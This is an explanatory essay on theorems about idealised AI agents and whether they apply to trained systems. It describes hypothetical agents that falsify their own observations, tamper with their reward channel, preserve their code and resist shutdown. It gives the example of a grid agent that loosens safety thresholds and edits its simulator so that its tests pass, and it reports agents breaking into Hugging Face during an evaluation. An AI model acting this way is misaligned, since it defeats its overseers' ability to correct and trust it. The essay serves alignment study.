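# Studying AI Designs That Can Be Analysed: Sound Starting Point or Streetlight Effect?

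## What has been proved about ideal agents

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of them study idealised designs, because they can analyse these with proofs. Critics reply that companies build powerful AI by training neural networks, so this work looks for answers where the reasoning is easy and not where the danger lies.

Researchers can call an AI design well understood when they can prove how anything that fits its definition must behave, without building or running it. The designs that allow this are idealised agents, mainly the expected-utility maximiser, which picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed utility function. Some of the proofs are nearly eighty years old and some are from 2026. A fair number of them show that the theory fails where a builder would need it.

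### Preferences and utility functions

The oldest result comes from game theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when a single utility function can describe an agent's choices between gambles. They worked with lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Write L ≽ M for "the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M". Their theorem, in its usual modern form, needs four axioms:

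- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both, in which case the agent is indifferent. It never finds two lotteries incomparable.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which "L with probability p, otherwise N" is exactly as good as M. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it rules a gamble out.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both L and M, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them.

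If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a function u that gives every outcome a number such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Conversely, anything that ranks lotteries by expected u satisfies the axioms.

The proof begins by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, for any outcome in between there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. By independence, one can replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. If a train ticket has a utility of 0.8 and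 an umbrella 0.4, a coin flip between them is equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 chance of the best outcome, so the agent prefers the coin flip to anything with a utility below 0.6.

The theorem is only about an agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy the axioms without storing any number resembling u. The theorem also doesn't limit what u can assign high values to, and it gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms.

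The usual argument for that last part is the money pump. In it, an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. A trader offers a cherry for the apple, and the agent pays and has $9. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry, which leaves the agent with $8, and the original apple for the banana, which leaves it with $7. The agent now has the apple it started with and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

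The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out the argument that people build on this. An agent is exploitable if a series of trades can lead it to a guaranteed loss of something it values. According to the argument, any agent that does not maximise expected utility is exploitable, and exploitability gets in the way of acting competently. Sophisticated systems are likely to act competently, so the argument concludes that they are likely to be expected-utility maximisers. The fruit example supports less than that. It applies only to failures of transitivity, and violations of the other axioms need separate money pumps. It also assumes that the agent judges each trade by itself, but an agent that looked three swaps ahead could decline the first. Whether the systems people build satisfy the axioms is a separate question.

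### AIXI, a definition of ideal learning

A utility function fixes what an agent is after but leaves open how it finds out about its world. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, fills in the rest. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent outputs an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. At step k, with m as the last step that counts, AIXI chooses

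$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be the true environment, and U is a universal machine that can run any program. The last sum covers every program that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This formalises the preference for simple explanations. The square bracket is the total reward from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima in front of it average over whatever the environment may return and assume the agent takes the best available action at each later step. The outermost "arg max" picks the action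 that starts the best such plan.

AIXI can learn from experience without a separate learning rule. Suppose only two programs fit the history so far. In the 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the 12-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, or 0.8 against 0.2 when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, so with one step left AIXI pulls the left lever. If there were more steps and the left lever gave 0, the 10-bit program would no longer reproduce the history. It would drop out of the sum, and AIXI would pull the right lever from then on.

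*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as intended to be a nearly parameter-free gold standard for general intelligence. Because AIXI is explicitly defined, researchers can ask what such an agent would do in situations that nobody would want to create.

### Agents that falsify their own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places four variants of AIXI in a world with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. The box represents any shortcut a capable machine might use to control its own sensors. The agents differ only in their utility function and in how they weight the future. The reinforcement learner's utility is its reward. The goal-seeker gets 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. The prediction-seeker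 gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and the knowledge-seeker scores higher the more possible environments it can rule out.

Three of them use the box. Ring and Orseau show that the reinforcement learner will do so at the latest when its estimate of the probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, the threshold is about 67 percent. At 0.9 it is about 91 percent. A much lower probability is enough for the goal-seeker, because its utility favours short routes. If faking success takes 3 steps of observation and real success takes 10 steps of action, it will use the box at any probability above 2 to the minus 7, which is under 1 percent. The prediction-seeker programs the box to emit something monotonous, which it then predicts perfectly.

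The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from writing its own observations, because they rule out no hypotheses about the world, so it mostly leaves the box alone.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. The box already gives the agent ample reward, so only a change to its code can interrupt the supply. The optimal reinforcement learner therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to preserve its code. They show this for a special case in which the code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing, and they argue that it holds more generally.

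They offer these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment; they only expect similar behaviour from the version that has to learn. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it behaves as designed. But that is little reassurance, since its utility function has no term for the people it might run experiments on, and it too tries to survive.

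Bill Hibbard proposed a different solution in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. ("Wireheading" usually means an agent stimulating its own reward signal.) He would define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, so that the agent would gain nothing from a faked observation. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent without one will have simpler and worse problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how designers would attach the right values to a model that the agent learns for itself.

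### Agents that interfere with their reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) start from that gap. They ask what an agent could ever learn about its goal from the rewards it receives, rather than putting a delusion box into the world and asking which agents use it.

Michael Cohen explains the set-up in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He assumes away most of the difficulty by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, the image is converted to a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has no program for the real world, so it must learn how its actions affect the reward.

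Two models of the world now fit everything the agent has seen. In one, reward equals the number on the box. In the other, reward equals the number that the camera picks up. They predict different rewards only if something gets between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. An agent that tries this receives a reward of 1, because its reward has always come through the camera. No observation can ever refute the second model, even though the designers intended the first. As Cohen, Hutter and Osborne put it, the agent can never disambiguate the message from the referent. The agent then does best by securing the channel that delivers its reward, and any additional control over its surroundings makes that channel a little safer.

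Getting from there to disaster takes six assumptions, which Cohen restates, with his own doubts about each, in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Cohen knows of exceptions, including a "pessimistic" agent that he designed himself.
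3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is about the physical signal. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might well have one, since "the world is a chessboard" takes much less describing than a world with a computer in it.
4. Testing which hypothesis is right costs little. A myopic agent, which cares only about the next few steps, would find the same test expensive.
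5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with rich enough options can probably bring it about. Sealing the agent and its operator in a box together might supply such an argument.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a contest that is winnable at all. The contest in question is with humans, over resources and infrastructure.

Cohen also estimated how likely the assumptions are to fail, deliberately erring towards optimism. He gave a 40 percent chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40 percent of the relevant agents, but only a 5 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent of them. He gave a 5 percent chance that the sixth assumption fails for even 1 percent. Adding up every route to survival he could think of, including laws and enforcement, he put the chance of survival at 61 percent at most.

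Several of the six assumptions contain the word "likely" or "probably", so the result is a conditional argument, not a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The central claim, that reward data cannot separate the signal from what it stands for, is much better supported than the steps from there to catastrophe. Some critics reply that systems trained on reward need not aim at reward, but this objection concerns trained systems more than the ideal agent.

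### Optimal policies and power

Another concern, besides falsified rewards, is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The argument was informal for a long time, until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned a version of it into theorems.

Their setting is the finite Markov decision process: a finite list of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, a reward for each state, and a discount rate γ that sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy collects the most discounted reward. Power, in everyday terms, is the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they measure it by averaging over goals:

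$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the most that an agent starting in state s can collect under reward function R, and the expectation is over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent doesn't control, and the fraction in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end, where the agent can only stay put, has POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state from which the agent can either stay or move to one other state and settle there has POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

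The theorems depend on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left and be switched off, which is a single final state, or go right and choose among three other final states. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, then only the final state matters to it. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. The right branch contains a copy of the left branch plus two more final states, so most ways of assigning the rewards favour going right.

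In the paper, "most reward functions" means that, for any distribution of rewards, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. This requires an exactly optimal policy and a finite environment with the required symmetry, which many environments with a shutdown state have. The result about larger sets of final states also requires an agent that maximises average reward, and so is very far-sighted. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and they left extending the theory to learned policies for later work. There are also exceptions. For example, if the only reward is for being switched off, the off state has the most POWER.

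*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removed the requirement of optimality. Its results instead require a decision-making procedure to be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as its goal, can lead it to choose different outcomes. Any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable, and so are many cruder ones.

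*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the use of these theorems as an argument for catastrophe. It argues that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, not pursuing goals to a catastrophic end, that feasible technical fixes would solve the problem they describe, and that an agent's behaviour under most reshufflings of its values is weak evidence of how it will behave with the values it has. The last objection seems the hardest to answer. In the fork example, 18 out of 24 is a count of possible assignments, not a 75 percent probability. Designers do not choose goals at random, so a theorem about the space of goals supports a forecast only when combined with a premise about which goals agents end up with. The theorems do refute an older reply, that talk of machines seeking power merely projects human instincts onto them, because the tendency they describe comes from the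 structure of the environment.

### Where the theory of ideal agents breaks down

None of these results describes a machine that anyone could run. AIXI's formula calls for a sum over every program that reproduces a given history. No procedure can find all of these programs, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce more. Some uncomputable quantities are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI may not be even limit-computable unless one accepts near-optimal actions. Ring and Orseau defended the use of uncomputable agents by arguing that only these can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes them useful for discussing limits. Theorems about AIXI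 therefore describe an upper limit on what agents can achieve.

A more surprising problem concerns the choice of U, the universal machine. Program length depends on the programming language, but for pure prediction this hardly matters in the long run, because enough data outweighs any initial bias. An agent, though, sees only the data that its own actions bring in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this fact to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing, ever", and define an environment that looks entirely normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call that outcome hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and everything else a combined weight of ε/2.

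While the agent obeys, the hell environment predicts the same observations as everything else, so no evidence counts against it. If ε is 0.01 and total reward ranges from 0 to 1, the expected reward for deviating is at most 0.01/1.01, a little under 1 percent of the maximum. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as it expects more than 1 percent from doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that, with a finite lifetime, every policy is what AIXI would do under some universal prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the construction to further classes of environments.

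This seriously weakens the idea of a nearly parameter-free standard, since a legitimate choice of parameter can produce any behaviour. Forcing the agent to explore occasionally would soon teach it that the hell it expects does not exist, but in a world with real traps, exploring would also eventually lead it into one.

AIXI also does not treat itself as part of the world it acts on, a limitation researchers call the problem of embedded agency. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons and does not suppose that the game is running his brain. None of AIXI's hypotheses include its own hardware wearing out or someone editing its code, so Ring and Orseau had to add that possibility by hand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out the related problem that AIXI cannot consider a world containing a second AIXI.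 AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated that way.

The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as parts of one history that a single program generates. Wyeth and Hutter examined the general assumption that this would fail, and their results are mixed. They prove that in one of the simplest possible environments, which returns whatever bit the agent outputs, there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the repaired agent's predictor never learns the pattern. But that sequence is chosen to make the predictor fail, and they do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself. A version with rescaled probabilities does learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, but the question remains open for random environments.

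Wyeth and Hutter think better of "reflective" AIXI, which was developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main centre of mathematical research on ideal agents. This version has access to a hypothetical oracle that can answer questions about machines with access to the same oracle, so the agent and its environment can be the same kind of machine. It is also limit-computable, which makes it closer than the original AIXI to something one could approximate. But it still assumes unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear what the theory implies for an agent that improves itself.

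### Successors and the Löbian obstacle

Self-improvement also causes trouble for another kind of ideal agent, which takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Suppose such an agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The successor is meant to take actions that the agent cannot foresee, so the agent needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

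Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that T already proves, so the agent cannot establish in T that T is trustworthy. It can check each of the successor's actions itself, which defeats the purpose, or it can build a successor that relies on a weaker system whose soundness T can prove. That successor faces the same choice, and if each generation takes the second option, each relies on a weaker system than the last. Researchers at MIRI named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

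How worrying this is depends on how seriously one takes agents that demand proof. People trust their own future judgement without proving anything about it, and an agent that weighs evidence might do the same, but it would lack the certainty that made proof attractive.

### The shutdown problem

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for solving the most practical of the open problems: operators can safely turn the agent off with a shutdown mechanism, the agent neither blocks nor triggers this mechanism, and the agent pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time.

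Expected-utility maximisers have trouble with the middle requirement. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it is switched off, and there is a 30 percent chance that somebody presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Reducing the chance of a press to 1 percent would raise this to 9.92, so the agent will do so if it can. If the two utilities were reversed, it would press the button itself for the same reason, and it is neutral only when they are exactly equal.

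In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI tried to find a utility function that would avoid this by combining one function for normal work with another for shutdown. One candidate adds exactly as much utility on shutdown as the agent loses by being shut down, which is 8 in the example. The agent is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but also to whether it works, so it lets the wire fall off if keeping it connected takes any effort. The researchers examined several such proposals, and none met all their requirements.

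In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the difficulty, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his version. An agent in his model can press the button, leave it alone or prevent others from pressing it. He makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available and satisfy a weakened form of the independence axiom, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the last decision. Under these assumptions, the agent acts on its preferences between the lotteries that its options lead to. It prevents shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and causes shutdown if it thinks it would do better switched off. Many agents would plausibly prevent shutdown.

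*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* responds by proposing agents that are not expected-utility maximisers. Incomplete preferences violate the completeness axiom, and non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of some goods can make up for a loss of others, violate continuity. The proposal splits every act into a shutdown variable and everything else, and requires that preferences over one not depend on preferences over the other. Such an agent can still be analysed with proofs, so analysable designs are not limited to expected-utility maximisers, though people who argue for or against studying such designs often write as if they were.

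### Understanding a design without making it safe

The strongest recent theorem about ideal maximisers, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives reason to be wary of them. It concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. This objective is a proxy, because the designer's real preferences are too complex to write down.

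They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the best a policy can do with no information about either the world or the designer's wishes. A randomly initialised robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is the best result from competently maximising an objective that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, and this is far worse, because a capable agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary target. Catastrophe is performance below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. Avoiding it requires

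$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the designer's real preferences. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent can reach the most reachable outcome when aiming for it. The number ε is close to zero when maximising an arbitrary objective yields almost nothing of value. The last term measures how much two biased coins differ, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability ε, and it grows as ε shrinks.

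Suppose V† is one half and ε is 2 to the minus 100, so that the coin term is 49 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must carry at least 49 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. That is a lot to specify but not obviously infeasible. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement "prohibitive" because they argue that, for a coding agent, a single outcome may take terabytes to specify and millions or billions of outcomes would be necessary. Their conclusion therefore rests on a judgement about the size of these numbers as well as on the proved inequality. The basic version also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little.

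Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random could hardly get a change accepted.

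Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy that carries very little information can yield better results than an uninformed policy, provided that a penalty keeps the agent close to harmless default behaviour. The safety comes from limiting how far the agent maximises. They add that many deployed systems have frozen parameters and do not explicitly optimise an objective over outcomes, and they leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

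Researchers can describe in some detail what an expected-utility maximiser is likely to do, and under which assumptions, when it has a loosely specified goal, a reward channel it can tamper with and an off switch. Much of this knowledge amounts to a case against building one. Researchers are far better able to predict what ideal maximisers would do than to make them safe.

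## Whether the theorems apply to systems that get built

Companies train their most capable AI systems by adjusting the numbers inside a large neural network until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down a utility function for the finished system to maximise, so anyone who wants to apply results about ideal agents to such a system has to argue that training tends to produce something that behaves like an ideal agent. The best-known attempt is the coherence argument, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched in 2007 and 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed from 2015.

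### The coherence argument in steps

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected-utility theory, a series of trades can lead it to a certain loss.
2. Losses of this kind waste resources, which makes the agent less competent at whatever it is doing.
3. Strong pressures push AI systems towards competence, so highly capable systems will have shed the preferences that made them exploitable.
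4. Those systems then satisfy the axioms, and by the representation theorem they act as if they maximised expected utility.

Early versions of step 3 relied on the AI to improve itself. Because an AI is made of code, it could rewrite any part of itself that wasted resources. Bales is unsure that AI systems would do this, and he bases the step on outside pressure instead: engineers work to make systems more capable, companies keep the best ones, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI.

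Step 4, like the theorem it relies on, concerns only how a system behaves, not whether it contains a utility function. Bales also adds a condition that is not among the four steps, that knowing all this must help somebody predict what the system will do. He rejects that condition, along with steps 1 and 3 as they stand, and then looks for weaker versions that are defensible.

### Violations that no trader can exploit

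Step 1 needs a money pump for each axiom, and nobody has found one for continuity. The nearest thing is a case where an agent will accept no risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk, a penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk, and so on, however small the risk. That is odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales gives the example of an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to infinite suffering. A swindler might ask it for £100 in return for a promise of infinite value, but the AI would first consider whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, and the money probably could.

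The dispute about completeness matters more, because the most extensive set of money pumps, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, uses completeness to derive the other axioms. Suppose an agent can't rank a ticket to Oslo against a ticket to Athens, and still can't when $10 is added to the Oslo ticket. It starts with the Oslo ticket and the $10. A trader offers the Athens ticket in exchange for both, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the Oslo ticket without the $10 in exchange for the Athens ticket, and the agent may accept that too, which leaves it $10 poorer than when it started.

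*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps, using an idea Elliott Thornley proposed in 2023. The agent only has to refuse any offer that it likes less than something it has already turned down. If it has traded Oslo plus $10 for a ticket to Athens, it refuses to trade Athens for plain Oslo. Sami Petersen then turned this idea into a formal choice rule that protects such agents from money pumps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent need not even behave as if it maximised expected utility.

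Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works when the aim is to predict behaviour, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. One possible reason is that an agent following Thornley's rule ends up keeping Athens and refusing Oslo, so an observer who saw only that last choice couldn't distinguish it from an agent that had preferred Athens to Oslo all along.

Another reply doesn't involve money pumps. A delivery planner might try to save both time and fuel, have no exchange rate between them, and change its route only if neither gets worse. On Monday a new route would save 3 hours but use 1 extra litre. On Tuesday another would save 3 litres but take 1 extra hour. The planner declines both, although accepting both would have saved 2 hours and 2 litres overall. It therefore does worse by both of its own measures, even though nobody has exploited it. By a standard result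 in welfare economics, a planner that never misses a joint gain like this (and can toss coins to choose between plans) acts as if it had a fixed exchange rate between time and fuel, which settles the comparisons its preferences had left open.

This seems to be the best argument that competition would favour complete preferences. But the planner has to foresee both offers and commit in advance. Designers may also want to leave preferences incomplete, as some proposals for the shutdown problem do.

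The independence axiom is also disputed. Bales notes a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, that the coherence argument fails under a rival decision theory. The usual argument for the axiom assumes that an agent which has seen how a coin landed stops caring about how it might have landed. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $50. On heads it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only loses the agent $50. An agent that pays anyway still gives weight to the world in which the coin landed heads, so the usual argument for independence does not apply to it. Garrabrant claims only that rational agents need not have a utility function,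 so they may still have one.

### How hard competence pushes

Even where a money pump exists, a capable system may not protect itself against it. Bales points to company boards, which decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has circular preferences even though each member's preferences are consistent. Boards face fierce competition and still use majority voting, so either the flaw does them little harm or the benefits of majority voting outweigh it.

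An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody knows of it, wants to take advantage of it and has the goods to trade. Most real exploitation works through fraud, force or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. The effort needed to make a system's preferences consistent could instead go into making it better at something like finance. An AI with inconsistent preferences can even see consistency as a defect. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor with the last preference reversed. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse.

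The comparison with boards has a weakness, which Bales partly concedes. An adversary who obtained an AI's source code might find its inconsistencies much more easily than anyone could find a board's. A program may also face far more offers in a day than a board does in a year.

Consistent choices can also be hard to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that an agent can work out its consistent choices in a reasonable time for a few simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. For those others, the agent must either settle for approximate maximisation or keep its choices consistent and give up on coming even close to the best result by its original goals. Bales doesn't think this problem is insurmountable, because a system could use a coarser picture of the world, or behave consistently only in the situations it meets most often or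 those where people are most likely to take advantage of it.

The remaining claim is that pressure against waste pushes systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise be. The title of AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes a similar claim. This is plausible, but other forces can outweigh that pressure, and researchers would need to measure how strong it is in trained models.

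The premise that a system is approximately a maximiser is also weaker than it sounds. Training shapes how a system behaves in the situations that occur during training, so the approximation is likely to be good there. But the most worrying results about ideal agents concern rare situations, such as a chance to seize the reward channel or disable an off switch. A system could make the maximiser's choice 99 times out of 100 and depart from it in just those rare cases, which could make it safer or more dangerous than an ideal maximiser.

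### A robot that only twitches

Suppose every step so far succeeds. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion would still exclude nothing, because some utility function fits any behaviour whatever. Take a robot that twitches its arm once a second and does nothing else. Write h for everything that has happened up to now and a for the next action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot would in fact do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

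The robot scores 100 over 100 seconds, and no other behaviour scores more, so it is a perfect expected-utility maximiser. It doesn't gather resources, and it lets anyone unplug it.

A clever machine that really set out to maximise this total might briefly stop twitching to disable its off switch, so that it could collect more points later. A stricter function prevents this by giving 0 for every second after the robot first does anything but twitch. Even a perfect maximiser of that function has no reason to guard itself, since doing so would count as a deviation.

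The same trick defends the agent from the previous section that paid $3 to get back the apple it started with. Perhaps, as Bales suggests for a similar case, its tastes depend on the time, and it valued a different fruit at each step. People often have preferences like this. A traveller who flies from London to Rome, then to Cairo, then back to London has paid three fares to end up where she began, and nobody thinks the airline has exploited her.

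The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides a short description of an agent's choices. An agent facing 10 outcomes has 45 pairs to choose between, and infinitely many lotteries, but if its choices satisfy the axioms, 10 numbers describe them all. Without chance, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to, and hardly anything remains except transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. It would be strange if meeting that requirement alone made a machine dangerous.

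*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's construction and extends it to every object in the universe, since anything maximises the function that assigns 1 to the effects it actually has. It then defends a narrower claim that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. This seems right, because the robot's utility function only records its twitches, so nobody could use it to predict one they didn't already know about. By contrast, a weak chess player who models a strong program as trying to win can tell how a game against it will probably end, even though he can't foresee any of its moves.

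So the robot shows that the danger has to come from an extra premise about which utility functions fit AI systems, not that maximisers are harmless. An appeal to simplicity doesn't supply that premise. It would rule out a system whose every action was arbitrary, since that would need a lookup table larger than the universe, but a motor wired to a random-number generator is simple and has no goals. Bales concludes that the argument becomes informative only when we restrict the possible utility functions, and a restriction is a substantive claim about future AI. If the function gives one point for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, the familiar worries about resources and survival come back, but the axioms don't select that function.

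### Preferences about results

Defenders reply that they meant agents that care about how the world turns out, not arbitrary functions over histories. They think training will produce such agents because it rewards results. If a developer grades a system on whether it finished a long task, a strategy that goes round in circles gets a lower grade, and training removes it, along with any preference for going in circles. Yudkowsky has defended this version of the argument. It answers Shah's objection directly by supplying the missing premise, but the argument then depends mainly on a forecast about what developers will train for rather than on a theorem.

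Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the forecast by email and online chat in November 2021. Shah summarised the view Yudkowsky had put to another researcher, Richard Ngo, as follows. Plans with very large effects fail unless something has predicted their consequences, looked for obstacles and searched for ways round them. Developers select for impressive work, so they'll eventually select for that kind of reasoning, but this selection doesn't determine the goals of the plans. Yudkowsky corrected details of the summary, including the suggestion that constraining goals was the only way to avoid disaster.

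Shah was in "violent agreement" that high-impact plans need such reasoning, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to deepen gradually, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break. He also saw a real chance that the reasoning would be aimed at something good enough without much special effort, and thought it might help to have systems that only propose plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky didn't consider this a significant improvement, because people would be carrying out a plan powerful enough to save the world without fully understanding it.

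It has since become harder to doubt that trained systems keep pursuing a result when they meet obstacles. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. A theory of twitching robots would not have led anyone to expect this. But that goal was closely tied to the agents' task, and one episode can't show whether a system's preferences stay the same across tasks, as a single utility function would require.

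Another objection is that even if useful systems will maximise something, they need not try to control everything. Suppose one trading program maximises only profit, and a second makes the same trade as the first whenever that trade is legal and otherwise does nothing. The second program also maximises a utility function, defined over its actions as well as their results. No money pump works on it, and it earns as much as the first program except where profit depends on breaking the law. Chess programs are a real example. Most consider only legal moves, and they play far better than any human without trying to control anything beyond the board.

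The best objections to this are practical:

- Results are cheaper to grade than conduct. A trading firm learns its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.
- The law-abiding trader copies a ruthless one, so somebody has to train the ruthless one first. That roughly doubles the cost, and a sufficiently capable original could do harm before the copy existed.
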